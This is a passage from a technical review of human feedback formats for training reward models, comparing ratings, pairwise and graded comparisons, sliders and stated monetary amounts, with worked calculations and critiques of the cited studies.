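For comparisons, Ji and colleagues adapt an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues to show that the loss falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. The data must again cover the answers that the best policy would choose, this time through comparisons that link them to the alternatives. But the guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows, so it does not rule out failure in the example with $n^2$ answers, where ratings failed. Its constants are also very large. For one prompt with 100 possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, one term of the bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until there are about 50 billion comparisons.

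The last theorem assumes the same bias in both formats. There are only two answers, and raters compare their distorted rewards under the Bradley–Terry model. According to the theorem, finding the better answer takes fewer than $0.25\,\sigma^2$ times as many ratings as comparisons. However, the proof calculates both numbers from upper bounds on the probability of error, and it misplaces a factor of 2 in the bound for ratings. Comparing the precision of the two formats directly gives a ratio of about $\sigma^2$ when the answers are close, so ratings need fewer labels if σ is below 1.

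Average ratings lie between 0 and 1 here, so a σ of 1 would be as large as the whole scale. A rater with a noise of 0.65 levels on a five-level scale has a σ of 0.16 in these units. By the corrected ratio, comparisons would then need about 38 times as many labels as ratings. The ratio is this large because, under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, people prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time. Anyone who rates this precisely would prefer the best answer much more often.

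Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have no provable advantage when bias and noise are equally strong in both formats. They think it reasonable to believe that people are less biased when they compare, since comparisons have worked well in practice. That may be true, but comparisons could also have worked well because they are less noisy, because they are faster to make, or because a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers. The theory does support the narrower claim that a bias affecting both formats equally, such as a preference for confident answers, is no reason to switch between them.

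### Evidence in favour of ratings

White and colleagues timed 20 people using both formats. The participants had no experience of the tasks, and each trained one simulated robot twice, once by rating clips as good or bad and once by comparing clips, in random order. Seven people trained a running robot, seven a swimming robot, and six a one-legged robot that had to learn a backflip. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and the clips were one to two seconds long.

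On average, people gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Each comparison showed two clips, so people saw more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0). For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many of the clips looked alike. This is a drawback of comparisons, since close pairs carry the most information.

At equal noise, ratings would have provided up to 61% more information per minute than comparisons. This is because all clips of a robot share one scale, and on a shared scale a well-placed good/bad rating is as informative as a comparison of nearly equal clips. If only the difference within each pair had mattered, comparisons would have provided 24% more information per minute, because one comparison is then as informative as two such ratings.

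The robots learned about equally well or somewhat better from ratings, but seven people per task are too few to establish a small difference. One participant's ratings produced a running robot with a final score below −10, while most other participants' robots ended above 20. White and colleagues therefore also plotted the three best participants for each format. Ratings were consistently ahead in this comparison, but selecting people by their results makes it less reliable. An expert did better with ratings on both the running and the swimming robot, but the expert was one of the authors and trained each robot only once per format. The backflip had no score, and the team judged from videos that the best one learned from ratings looked better.

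In questionnaires, participants found ratings less demanding and less frustrating than pairwise comparisons, and felt they had done the task more successfully when giving ratings. Yet they liked the two formats equally, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The two formats also used different training losses, so the study tests complete methods more than it tests human judgement.

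*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared the two formats on machine translation. People either rated translations on a five-point scale or chose the better of two. They agreed with each other, and with their own earlier judgements, to a similar degree in both formats. Standardised ratings were the most reliable. Standardising means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in severity and in how widely people spread their ratings.

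Reliability coefficients for the two formats are not quite comparable. If two people's standardised ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and we use those ratings to infer which of two random translations each person prefers, the agreement coefficient for the preferences is only about 0.33. It is lower because the preferences discard the size of the differences, not because the people have become noisier. Equal coefficients would therefore mean that people were more accurate when comparing than when rating.

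The same study's results on learning are better evidence for ratings. Reward models learned more easily from ratings than from comparisons, and generalised better. A reward model trained on ratings of 800 translations improved a translation system by more than one point of BLEU, a standard score for overlap with reference translations. The advantage of ratings over comparisons fits the equal-noise calculation, in which ratings carry more information because they include the size of differences. It also suggests that differences in raters' severity are a weak reason to avoid ratings when each person rates enough items to standardise their scores.

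The speed difference between the two formats has different causes in each setting. Shah's workers had to think of a number, which is slow, while the robot raters only had to press one of two buttons. Comparing also requires viewing two items. This hardly matters for one-second clips, but if each answer takes two minutes to read, most of the time goes to reading, and a comparison takes nearly as long as two ratings.

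### Deciding with a pilot

Developers can sometimes choose between ratings and comparisons before measuring anything. If they need to know whether answers meet a fixed standard, they need ratings, or at least comparisons with something of known quality. If nobody can describe the levels of the rating scale clearly enough for raters to tell them apart, comparisons are the safer choice.

In other cases, a pilot can measure noise and time in both formats. As in the pilot for rating levels, four people could judge everything twice, a week apart, but with 60 pairs of items in each format. Two people should start with ratings and two with comparisons. The items in each pair should be as close in quality as those in the real data set will be, and the same person should rate both. The second time, the items in each comparison should appear in the opposite order, so that a habit of choosing the one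 on the left shows up as inconsistency.

The developer then needs two figures from the repeats:

- $f$, the share of comparisons in which a person changed their choice. If gaps in quality follow a normal distribution, the perceived differences on the two occasions have a correlation of $\rho_c = \cos(\pi f)$.
- $\rho_r$, the correlation between the two occasions for the difference between a pair's ratings. Its noise includes the rounding to levels, so the number of levels needs no further correction away from the ends of the scale.

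They give the squared noise ratio, and multiplying it by the ratio of the times gives the cost of comparing relative to rating:

$$\lambda^2 = \frac{1/\rho_c - 1}{1/\rho_r - 1}, \qquad Q = \lambda^2\,\frac{t_c}{t_r},$$

where $t_c$ is the average time for a comparison and $t_r$ the average time for one rating.

Suppose people changed 20% of their choices and the rating differences had a correlation of 0.70. Then $\rho_c$ is 0.81 and $\lambda^2$ is 0.55. If a comparison takes 90 seconds and a rating 55, $Q$ is 0.90. Whether that is low enough depends on what the reward has to recover:

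| Purpose | Comparisons are better if $Q$ is below |
|---|---|
| Order of two answers to the same prompt | 1.27 |
| Size of the difference between them | 0.62 |
| Position of many items on a shared scale | 0.31 |

*Own calculation. The last two limits apply when people change 20% of their choices.*

The limits for size are lower because the items in many pairs are far apart, and comparing them gives little information. Averaged over all pairs, a comparison keeps 16% of the information in the perceived difference when people change 10% of their choices, 31% when they change 20%, and 44% when they change 30%. The limit for a shared scale equals this percentage, and the limit for differences within a pair is twice as high.

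In the example, comparisons would give about 40% more information per hour than ratings for choosing the better of two answers. For placing robot clips on a shared scale, ratings would give almost three times as much as comparisons. Reinforcement learning on a language model depends on the size of the differences between answers to the same prompt, and ratings would give about 45% more information per hour about those.

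With 240 repeats per format, the estimate of $\lambda^2$ has a standard error of roughly 35%, and more if some people or pairs are much less consistent than others. The pilot is therefore precise enough to favor ratings for the robot clips, but not to choose a format in the other two cases. Halving the standard error would take four times as many repeats, which is worthwhile only for a very large data set. For a smaller data set, either format is acceptable, and the developer can choose whichever existing tools support or raters find less tiring.

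Repeated judgements don't reveal bias, because a rater who always rewards a confident tone is consistent. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers. For a chatbot, these could be pairs of answers in which the developer has put a factual error into the more confident one. If raters miss the error much more often in one format, the developer should avoid that format even if it is less noisy. If they miss it equally often in both, the developer should improve the instructions or use more expert raters, and can choose the format based on $Q$.

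## Asking for graded comparisons or combining them with ratings

A developer can ask raters for graded comparisons, or ask them to rate each answer and then compare the two. Both methods capture how much better one answer is than the other, which plain comparisons don't, but each brings back some problems of rating scales.

### What the grades add

With six grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a rater reports which option seems better and roughly by how much. The table shows how much of the information in the perceived difference the grades preserve, assuming the rater's noise has standard deviation $s$ and "better" and "much better" start at perceived differences of 1$s$ and 2$s$.

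| True gap | Plain comparison | Six grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 92% |
| 1$s$ | 44% | 90% |
| 2$s$ | 13% | 78% |
| 3$s$ | 1.5% | 46% |

*Own calculation, for normal noise and known cut points.*

Grading helps most when the items are clearly different. At a gap of 2$s$, one graded comparison is as informative as six plain ones, as long as choosing a grade doesn't make the rater noisier.

A rater's severity still cancels out, but differences in how raters use the grades do not. If Ana says "much better" when she perceives a gap of at least 1 and Ben only when he perceives a gap of at least 3, their pooled grades are as hard to interpret as pooled ratings from a lenient and a strict rater. The top grade also saturates, so it can't distinguish between gaps above its threshold.

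In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the grade and the difference in helpfulness ratings. In 93% of strong preferences, the two answers' ratings differed by three or four levels. The annotators rated both answers just before comparing them, so they may have chosen grades to match their ratings.

Annotators agreed only moderately on the grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were more than two steps apart. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing dissenting grades raises agreement whether or not those grades were wrong.

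### A threshold model for differences

The threshold model for single ratings also works for graded comparisons if we replace quality with a difference in quality. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) uses this version to train reward models. Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, and suppose the rater perceives $\Delta + e$, where $e$ is logistic noise. Six cut points $c_{-3} < c_{-2} < c_{-1} < c_1 < c_2 < c_3$ divide the perceived differences into seven grades, from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (A is much better).

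The perceived difference lies below a cut point $c$ with probability $F(c-\Delta)$, where $F(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each grade $z$:

$$P(z=k) = \begin{cases} F(c_{k+1}-\Delta) - F(c_k-\Delta) & k = 1, 2, 3\\ F(c_1-\Delta) - F(c_{-1}-\Delta) & k = 0\\ F(c_k-\Delta) - F(c_{k-1}-\Delta) & k = -1, -2, -3 \end{cases}$$

with $c_4 = \infty$ and $c_{-4} = -\infty$. For example, take cut points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and an answer A that is better by 1:

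| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |

With a single cut point at zero, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. With two cut points, at $-c$ and $c$, it is the Rao–Kupper model, which statisticians have used for comparisons with ties since 1967.

The loss and training work as they do for single ratings. A developer can let all six cut points vary freely or require $c_{-k} = -c_k$, which assumes that raters would give the mirror-image grade if someone swapped the answers. Free cut points can account for raters' habit of favouring the answer shown second.

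The cut points need a penalty on their size. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair within its correct grade, multiplying all rewards and cut points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so training could increase both without limit. Contradictions in real grades limit this growth, but a large network can memorise a small data set. The penalty's weight then partly determines the scale of the rewards.

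### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers had already used grades by modifying the Bradley–Terry loss in three ways. The margin loss, $-\log F(\Delta - m)$, subtracts a larger $m$ for a stronger preference. The scaled loss, $-m\log F(\Delta)$, has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times. The soft-label loss treats a grade as a probability $q$ that A is better:

$$L = -q\log F(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-F(\Delta)\big).$$

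These losses differ in the reward gap they aim for:

| Loss | Best gap for "slightly better" | Best gap for the top grade | Values that set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | No limit | No limit | Chosen, e.g. margins of 1 and 3 |
| Scaled | No limit | No limit | Chosen, e.g. weights of 1 and 3 |
| Soft label | 1.1 | 2.9 | Chosen, e.g. probabilities of 75% and 95% |
| Threshold | Middle of the grade, 1.0 in the example | No limit | Fitted cut points |

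*Own calculation, for a single pair.*

Margin and weighted losses never penalise a large gap on a pair rated "slightly better". If the reward model already scores A 10 points above B, raising the gap to 11 still lowers both losses. The soft-label and threshold losses pull the gap back towards a moderate value. But soft labels also pull the gap for top-grade pairs back towards 2.9, even though some of those pairs may be much further apart.

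Afsharrad and colleagues compared the losses on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each on HelpSteer2 and on its successor *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which extends the graded comparisons to more tasks and languages. They tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave twelve sets of results.

| Loss | Average score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, symmetric cut points | 71.1% | 7 of 12 |
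| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold, free cut points | 68.0% | 1 |
| Threshold, free cut points | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

*Own averages of the published scores. The all-threshold loss turns each grade into six yes-or-no questions, like the loss that Peng and colleagues used for ratings.*

The symmetric version scored highest, but it beat scaled Bradley–Terry by less than two points. The version with free cut points has only three more parameters, yet it scored 3.5 points lower on average. Such a small change to the model should hardly matter, so scores may vary a lot between training runs, but the results tables give no error ranges.

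Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the threshold model's mistakes on RewardBench were much milder than those of plain Bradley–Terry training. It preferred wrong answers by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8. But these margins are on different scales, because the penalty on cut points holds down the threshold model's rewards and the Bradley–Terry loss has no such term. A fair comparison would first divide each model's margins by its typical reward gap. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, isn't affected by the difference in scale.

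Afsharrad and colleagues then tested how well the models predict the grade on 448 held-out pairs. The threshold model was exactly right in 29.7% of cases and within one grade in 72.5%. They also took reward models trained with the other losses and fitted cut points to them afterwards. None of these got more than 16.1% exactly right or 48.7% within one grade, and they conclude that the cut points and the reward model must be trained together.

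But those baselines are suspiciously weak. In the data of Wang and colleagues, about 22% of pairs have an overall grade of 0 and another 33% are one grade away. If the held-out pairs are similar, always guessing 0 would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. Even with useless rewards, fitted cut points should do about that well, so something probably went wrong in the fitting. For example, the reward gaps may have been much larger on the training pairs than on new ones.

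The zeros also fit the model poorly. Wang and colleagues got a 0 only by averaging grades that disagreed, such as −1, −1 and 1, but the threshold model treats a 0 as one person's judgment that the answers are about equal.

In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one grade. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades did no visible harm either.

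### When a grade can stand for a probability

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the modified Bradley–Terry losses have no model of the rater behind them. For soft labels, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, had already supplied one. They convert each grade to a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and require that its average for any pair equal the share $p$ of people who prefer A:

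$$\mathbb E[q \mid x, y_A, y_B] = p.$$

The "wisdom of the crowd" condition allows individual raters to be far off, as long as their errors average out and changing the number of grades introduces no bias. An ordinary choice, recorded as 0 or 1, meets this condition if the raters are a random sample of the population.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, raters can meet the condition by answering 0.5 in 60% of cases and 1 in 40%. The average label is 0.7, as with plain choices, but the variance of a single label is 0.06 instead of 0.21.

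The soft-label loss is linear in $q$, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Coarse and fine labels therefore lead to the same reward model when data is unlimited. With limited data, finer labels give the model less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues analyze this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random signs and limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They prove that the complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones, as long as both meet the condition, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the difference.

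To test this, they used a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model to calculate $p$ for each of 80,000 answer pairs. They drew labels of different fineness from these values and trained two small language models five times on each kind of label.

| Feedback | Possible labels | Label variance at $p=0.7$ | RewardBench, Llama 1B | RewardBench, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0, 1 | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
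| Three levels | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact | $p$ itself | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

*The variances are an own calculation.*

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option, which also removes most of the variance. On held-out pairs from the training data set, accuracy rose by at most half a point.

This experiment could not show whether people meet the condition, because the simulation guaranteed it. For the finer scale to help, a person would have to choose a middle grade when the population is divided, which is different from having a weak preference. If 70% of people strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, honest raters will use only the extreme grades. The condition then holds, but the finer scale doesn't help. Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" in the instructions as "75% of the population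 think this response is better". That asks raters to predict other people's opinions, and some will be bad at it.

If raters violate the condition, the reward model learns the wrong gap, and more data won't correct it. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, which is a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model, but raters always call A "slightly better" and the developer records 0.75. Training will move the learned gap towards 1.1. Plain choices would be noisier but have the right average, and in this example their mean squared error is lower once there are more than four judgements of similar pairs.

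The rewards can still be in the right order if raters understate all preferences in the same way, but the order can be wrong if the bias depends on something else, such as a confident tone. The threshold model is safer when the only problem is that the developer assigned the wrong number to a grade, because it learns where each grade begins. It still needs separate cut points for Ana and Ben if they use the grades differently.

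Liu and colleagues also tested whether pairs labelled as ties are worth keeping. When a quarter of the 32,768 training pairs were ties, accuracy on held-out pairs was about one point higher than with no ties, though this difference is within the variation between runs. RewardBench scores showed no consistent trend. Training failed when all the pairs were ties, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

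### Sliders for comparing robot movements

Researchers in robotics had earlier replaced the grades with a slider. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people watched two robot movements and placed a slider between them, from −1 (strongly prefer Q) to 1 (strongly prefer P). The model of the rater is

$$\psi = \min\!\big(1, \max(-1, \Delta/\beta)\big), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{round}(\psi + \nu),$$

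where $\nu$ is normal noise and the answer is rounded to the nearest mark on the slider. The parameter $\beta$ is the reward gap at which a person pushes the slider all the way. If $\beta$ is 4, a gap of 2 puts the slider at 0.5, and any gap of 4 or more puts it at 1. The method estimates $\beta$ for each person, which corrects for how widely people spread their answers.

Unlike the threshold model, this model adds noise after clipping, so no amount of data can distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50.

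Wilde and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and height. Without noise, a choice between two movements shows only which side of a boundary the weights lie on, while a slider answer between the two ends gives an exact equation relating the weights and $\beta$, so it rules out more possibilities.

In simulations of a driving task with ten features, 20 slider answers gave weights closer to the true ones than 20 answers on a three-way scale (P, Q or about equal). When the software chose the most informative questions, the cosine similarity between learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way scale. When it chose questions at random, the similarities were 0.75 and 0.64.

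The team then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, about a robot arm serving a drink. Each person answered ten questions per method. Models trained on slider answers predicted further slider answers significantly better than models trained on three-way choices, but people did not rate the movements learned from slider answers significantly higher. Those movements scored slightly lower when the questions were random and slightly higher when the software chose them. People also found the three-way choice easier, and their ratings of how well each format let them express themselves did not differ significantly.

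The slider was probably finer than it needed to be. Its 21 positions were 0.1 apart, while the noise estimated from pilot trials had a standard deviation of 0.35. By the rounding formula from the section on rating levels, seven positions would have kept about 93% of the information in responses away from the ends of the slider.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Grades and sliders measure the difference between two answers in a pair, but training a language model also involves trade-offs between prompts. According to Whitfill and Slocum, knowing only which answer in each pair is better can't settle those trade-offs. In their proof, two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any algorithm that learns from them must give both developers the same model, although they want different ones.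 A scale with only a few grades helps only if its top grade doesn't lump together improvements of very different sizes, and raters might call both a medical correction and a large improvement in style "much better".

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 amounts for pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set. For an amount $w$, the loss is

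$$L = \big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) - w\big)^2.$$

The labellers informally estimated that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. They did not have to pay the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly.

On held-out pairs, a model trained on the stated amounts predicted them with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone, which was not given the amounts. This shows that the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn and that choices don't fully reveal, but not that the amounts measure what matters.

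Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution has thinner tails than a logistic one. This isn't evidence against the model, which assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of the same pair and doesn't restrict how gaps are distributed across different pairs.

In a more direct test, labellers chose between two simple models that differed on three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The same labellers supplied the amounts and the final verdicts, so consistency with their earlier answers may have helped. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

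With ordinary fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and depended on the settings. Both methods used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of cases, compared with 51.1% for those trained on choices. Weighting each case by its stated value widened the gap, to 56.7% for amounts and 52.8% for choices. On Arena-Hard, which measures wins against GPT-4, the score rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. The strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model mattered more than the kind of label, since changing it moved the unweighted figure for amounts between 34% and 65%.

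The hardest problem is comparing amounts between people. Ten dollars may mean little to one labeller and a lot to another, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by one constant doesn't change which model is best, but the theorem doesn't cover using a different constant for each labeller.

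Suppose Ana judges medical prompts and her amounts have a standard deviation of $20, while Ben judges casual chat and his have one of $1. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation makes a $20 medical correction count as much as a $1 improvement in style, which removes the difference the amounts were meant to measure. Assigning prompts at random would prevent this, because both labellers would see a similar mix. Even then, the division assumes that everyone cares equally about the average improvement. In the actual data, labellers agreed on about 67% of a small shared set, which suggests that their judgements also contained considerable noise or real disagreement.

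### Using ratings and comparisons together

Amounts of money still describe only differences. To learn whether an answer is good in itself, a developer can add ratings and fit both kinds of data with one set of qualities. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of quality $r_0$. For a comparison grade $z$ and a rating $t$, both centred on zero, their model is

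$$P(z) \propto f(z)\,e^{z(r_A-r_B)}, \qquad P(t) \propto g(t)\,e^{t(r_A-r_0)}.$$

The function $f$ gives the distribution of grades when two items are equally good, and $g$ gives the distribution of ratings for an item as good as the reference. If the grades −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely for equal items, a quality gap of 1 changes their probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. Fitting the model estimates $r_0$ along with the items' qualities, which puts comparisons and ratings on one scale.

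The threshold model learns where the grades begin, whereas here the developer chooses $f$ and $g$ in advance. In return, the loss has a single best solution when quality is a linear function of known features. Fageot and colleagues also prove that raising an item's rating never lowers its estimated quality relative to the reference, and that changing one judgement moves the estimates by only a limited amount. A neural reward model doesn't satisfy the linearity assumption. All raters share the same $r_0$, so a developer would need a separate one for each rater to account for some being harsher than others.

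Their simulations compare ways of spending a fixed budget on judgements of 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the software picked items at random, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix recovered the items' qualities about equally well, with a slight advantage for comparisons.

Combining ratings with comparisons helped in a setting designed to favour the mix, where a few items were far better than the rest and the accuracy measure gave most of its weight to the best ones. A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. The software collected ratings first, then spent the rest of the budget comparing the items that looked best. With the largest budget and items grouped into five known clusters, the weighted correlation with true quality rose from about 0.6 for either format alone to over 0.9 for a mix. The mix worked about equally well with anywhere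 from 10% to 90% of the budget spent on comparisons.

In these runs, only the mixed budgets allowed comparisons to focus on the best items. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing the pairs well, which a developer could also do after a first round of comparisons. The simulated raters also followed the model and could rate an item many times with independent noise each time, which makes ratings at the end of the scale more informative than they would be from one real person.

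Wang and colleagues tested combining human ratings with graded comparisons of the same HelpSteer2 answers. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter model to predict the helpfulness ratings by minimizing squared error, then continued training it on the comparisons. The model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench.

| Loss for comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
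|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Training on ratings first improved the results with all three losses, but only the scaled loss then beat training on ratings alone, by 0.7 points. That gain is uncertain, since sampling error in a score like this is at least half a point. Wang and colleagues reached 94.1%, the highest RewardBench score as of October 2024, by moving the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage of training.

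The combined model also learned from more judgements than either of the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on more ratings of new answers would have worked as well. Fageot and colleagues held the budget fixed, but only in simulation.

Training in two stages has another drawback, because the second stage loses the meaning of the rating scale. A developer who needs that scale can train on both at once by minimising

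$$L = -\sum_{\text{ratings}} \log P(y \mid \hat r) \;-\; \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(z \mid \hat r_A - \hat r_B),$$

with a threshold model and a separate noise level for each kind of judgement. The ratings fix the position of the scale, and the comparisons separate answers that received the same rating. This loss treats a person's rating and comparison of the same answers as independent. If the person misread an answer, both judgements will contain the mistake, and the model will be too confident.

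Collecting both ratings and comparisons adds little time when most of the work is reading. If each answer takes two minutes to read and each judgement takes ten seconds, adding a comparison to two ratings lengthens the task by about 4%. A developer can reduce this further by asking for comparisons only when the two ratings are equal or one level apart.

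## Checking what the learned reward has recovered

The simplest test of a reward model is to compare its predictions with human judgements that weren't used in training. The result is hard to interpret alone, because noise in the judgements may cause a poor match, and the match may be good only because the test items are easy to tell apart. The following checks help to separate these causes, and most need some new judgements.

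### The ceiling set by reliability

Suppose a reward model's predictions have a correlation of 0.62 with single held-out ratings. The developer can have a second person rate a sample of the same items and use the correlation between the two people's ratings to estimate the reliability, $\rho$. Because only one of the two variables is noisy when a single rating is compared with latent quality, that correlation is higher, at $\sqrt{\rho}$. With a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect model correlates at most 0.77 with single ratings, so this model's correlation with latent quality is about 0.80 (0.62 divided by 0.77).

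Averaging $n$ ratings per test item raises the reliability to $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With four ratings it becomes 0.86, and the ceiling rises to 0.93.

The second rating should come from a different person, because a rater's consistent leniency makes their ratings agree with each other and look more reliable than they are. The typical rater in the video-quality experiments had a shift of 0.34 levels and noise of 0.65. If the items' qualities have a standard deviation of 0.9, ratings by two such people correlate at 0.60, but two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.69. Using 0.69 would put the ceiling at 0.83, which is too high even for a perfect model to reach, so the developer might look for faults that don't exist. Neither method reveals a bias that all raters share, because it counts as a real difference between items.

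Reliability also depends on which items the sample contains. If half the variance in quality lies between prompts, reliability among answers to the same prompt falls to 0.43 in this example, and the ceiling falls to 0.66. Reinforcement learning on a language model uses differences within a prompt, so the lower ceiling applies. With 200 items rated twice, the standard error of the ceiling is about 0.03. If a model scores well above the ceiling, the test is faulty. The training data may contain copies of test items, or the test set may cover a wider range of quality than the re-rated sample.

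A model's accuracy on pairwise comparisons also has a ceiling. If two people choose the same winner in 68% of pairs, a perfect model will match a single person's choice in 68% to 80% of them. The ceiling is 80% if all pairs are equally hard, and about 76% if gaps in quality follow a normal distribution.

### Accuracy between levels and within them

If raters use five levels equally often, 20% of random pairs are tied, and held-out ratings can't test whether the model orders those pairs correctly. In practice the share is often larger, because raters favour some levels and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) combined three people's ratings of chatbot answers on a seven-level scale, and 41% of the pairs were tied.

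Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for untied and tied pairs. Two reward models might both order 90% of the untied pairs correctly, while one orders tied pairs at chance and the other gets 70% of them right. If 20% of pairs are tied, their true accuracies are 82% and 86%, but they score the same on the held-out ratings. The second model will be better at picking the best of ten answers, since the top candidates often share a rating level.

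To measure accuracy within levels, the developer has to collect comparisons of items with equal ratings. People usually prefer one of the two. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, the majority chose a winner in two thirds of the tied pairs, although the form asked annotators to use "equal" sparingly.

Items with equal ratings can also differ greatly. With rating noise of 0.65 levels, the true gap between two items rated once each and given the same rating has a standard deviation of about one level, except near the ends of the scale. If people's comparisons are as noisy as their ratings, a perfect model would match about 76% of their choices between such items. An accuracy near 50% means that the model's scores within a level are arbitrary. This is most likely when the loss pulls the scores of all items in a level together, and the obvious remedy is to add comparisons to the training data.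 With 300 comparisons, the standard error of the accuracy is about three percentage points.

### Predicted and observed levels

A threshold model predicts how often each level should occur, and the developer can compare this with how often it does occur. The average rating is not enough. Suppose a reward model gives a group of answers a quality of 3, but half of them have quality 2 and half have quality 4:

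| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |
| Observed share | 11% | 28% | 21% | 28% | 11% |

*Own calculation, for noise of 0.65 levels and cut points halfway between levels.*

Both rows average 3.0, but the missing 3s show that something is wrong. Having several people rate the same answer can identify the problem. If their ratings are similar, the reward model has overlooked a feature that separates good answers from bad ones. If they disagree, the problem is differences between raters, and no single quality value will describe their views.

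In the human study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same simulator score. The team takes this as a sign that people care about things the score leaves out, but noise would produce the same pattern in single ratings.

The developer should make this comparison separately for low, middling and high predicted quality, and again for each rater. In the earlier example, one rater avoids the extremes and gives very good items the top level in 32% of cases, while a colleague does so in 68%. A model with common cut points would predict 50% for both, which matches the pooled ratings exactly. But with 100 ratings per person, each rater's share is more than three standard errors from that prediction. Fitting separate cut points for each rater would fix this.

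Language models that stand in for human raters need the same check. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave many answers the top level, 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5% and mostly chose 5 or 6. The model's ratings still differed less from the average of three people's ratings (by 0.90 levels) than a fourth person's did (by 1.08). A rater that stays near the middle of the usual range is rarely far from that average, so the smaller difference doesn't show that the model judged the answers better.

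### Judging in a different format

A reward model may learn quirks of the format people used to give their judgements, and a test in the same format will count those quirks in its favour. Bansal and colleagues examined this using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compared pairs, with four people judging each answer or pair. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. The researchers then checked whether the ratings ranked each pair the same way as the direct comparison.

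| Ratings and comparison | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 41% | 42% |
| A tie in one format only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

The paper describes this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but in most of those, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Where both formats gave a winner, the winners differed in about a third of pairs. That is still a lot, and the formats agreed in only 41% of all cases, not far above the 33% expected from unrelated judgements with the same share of ties.

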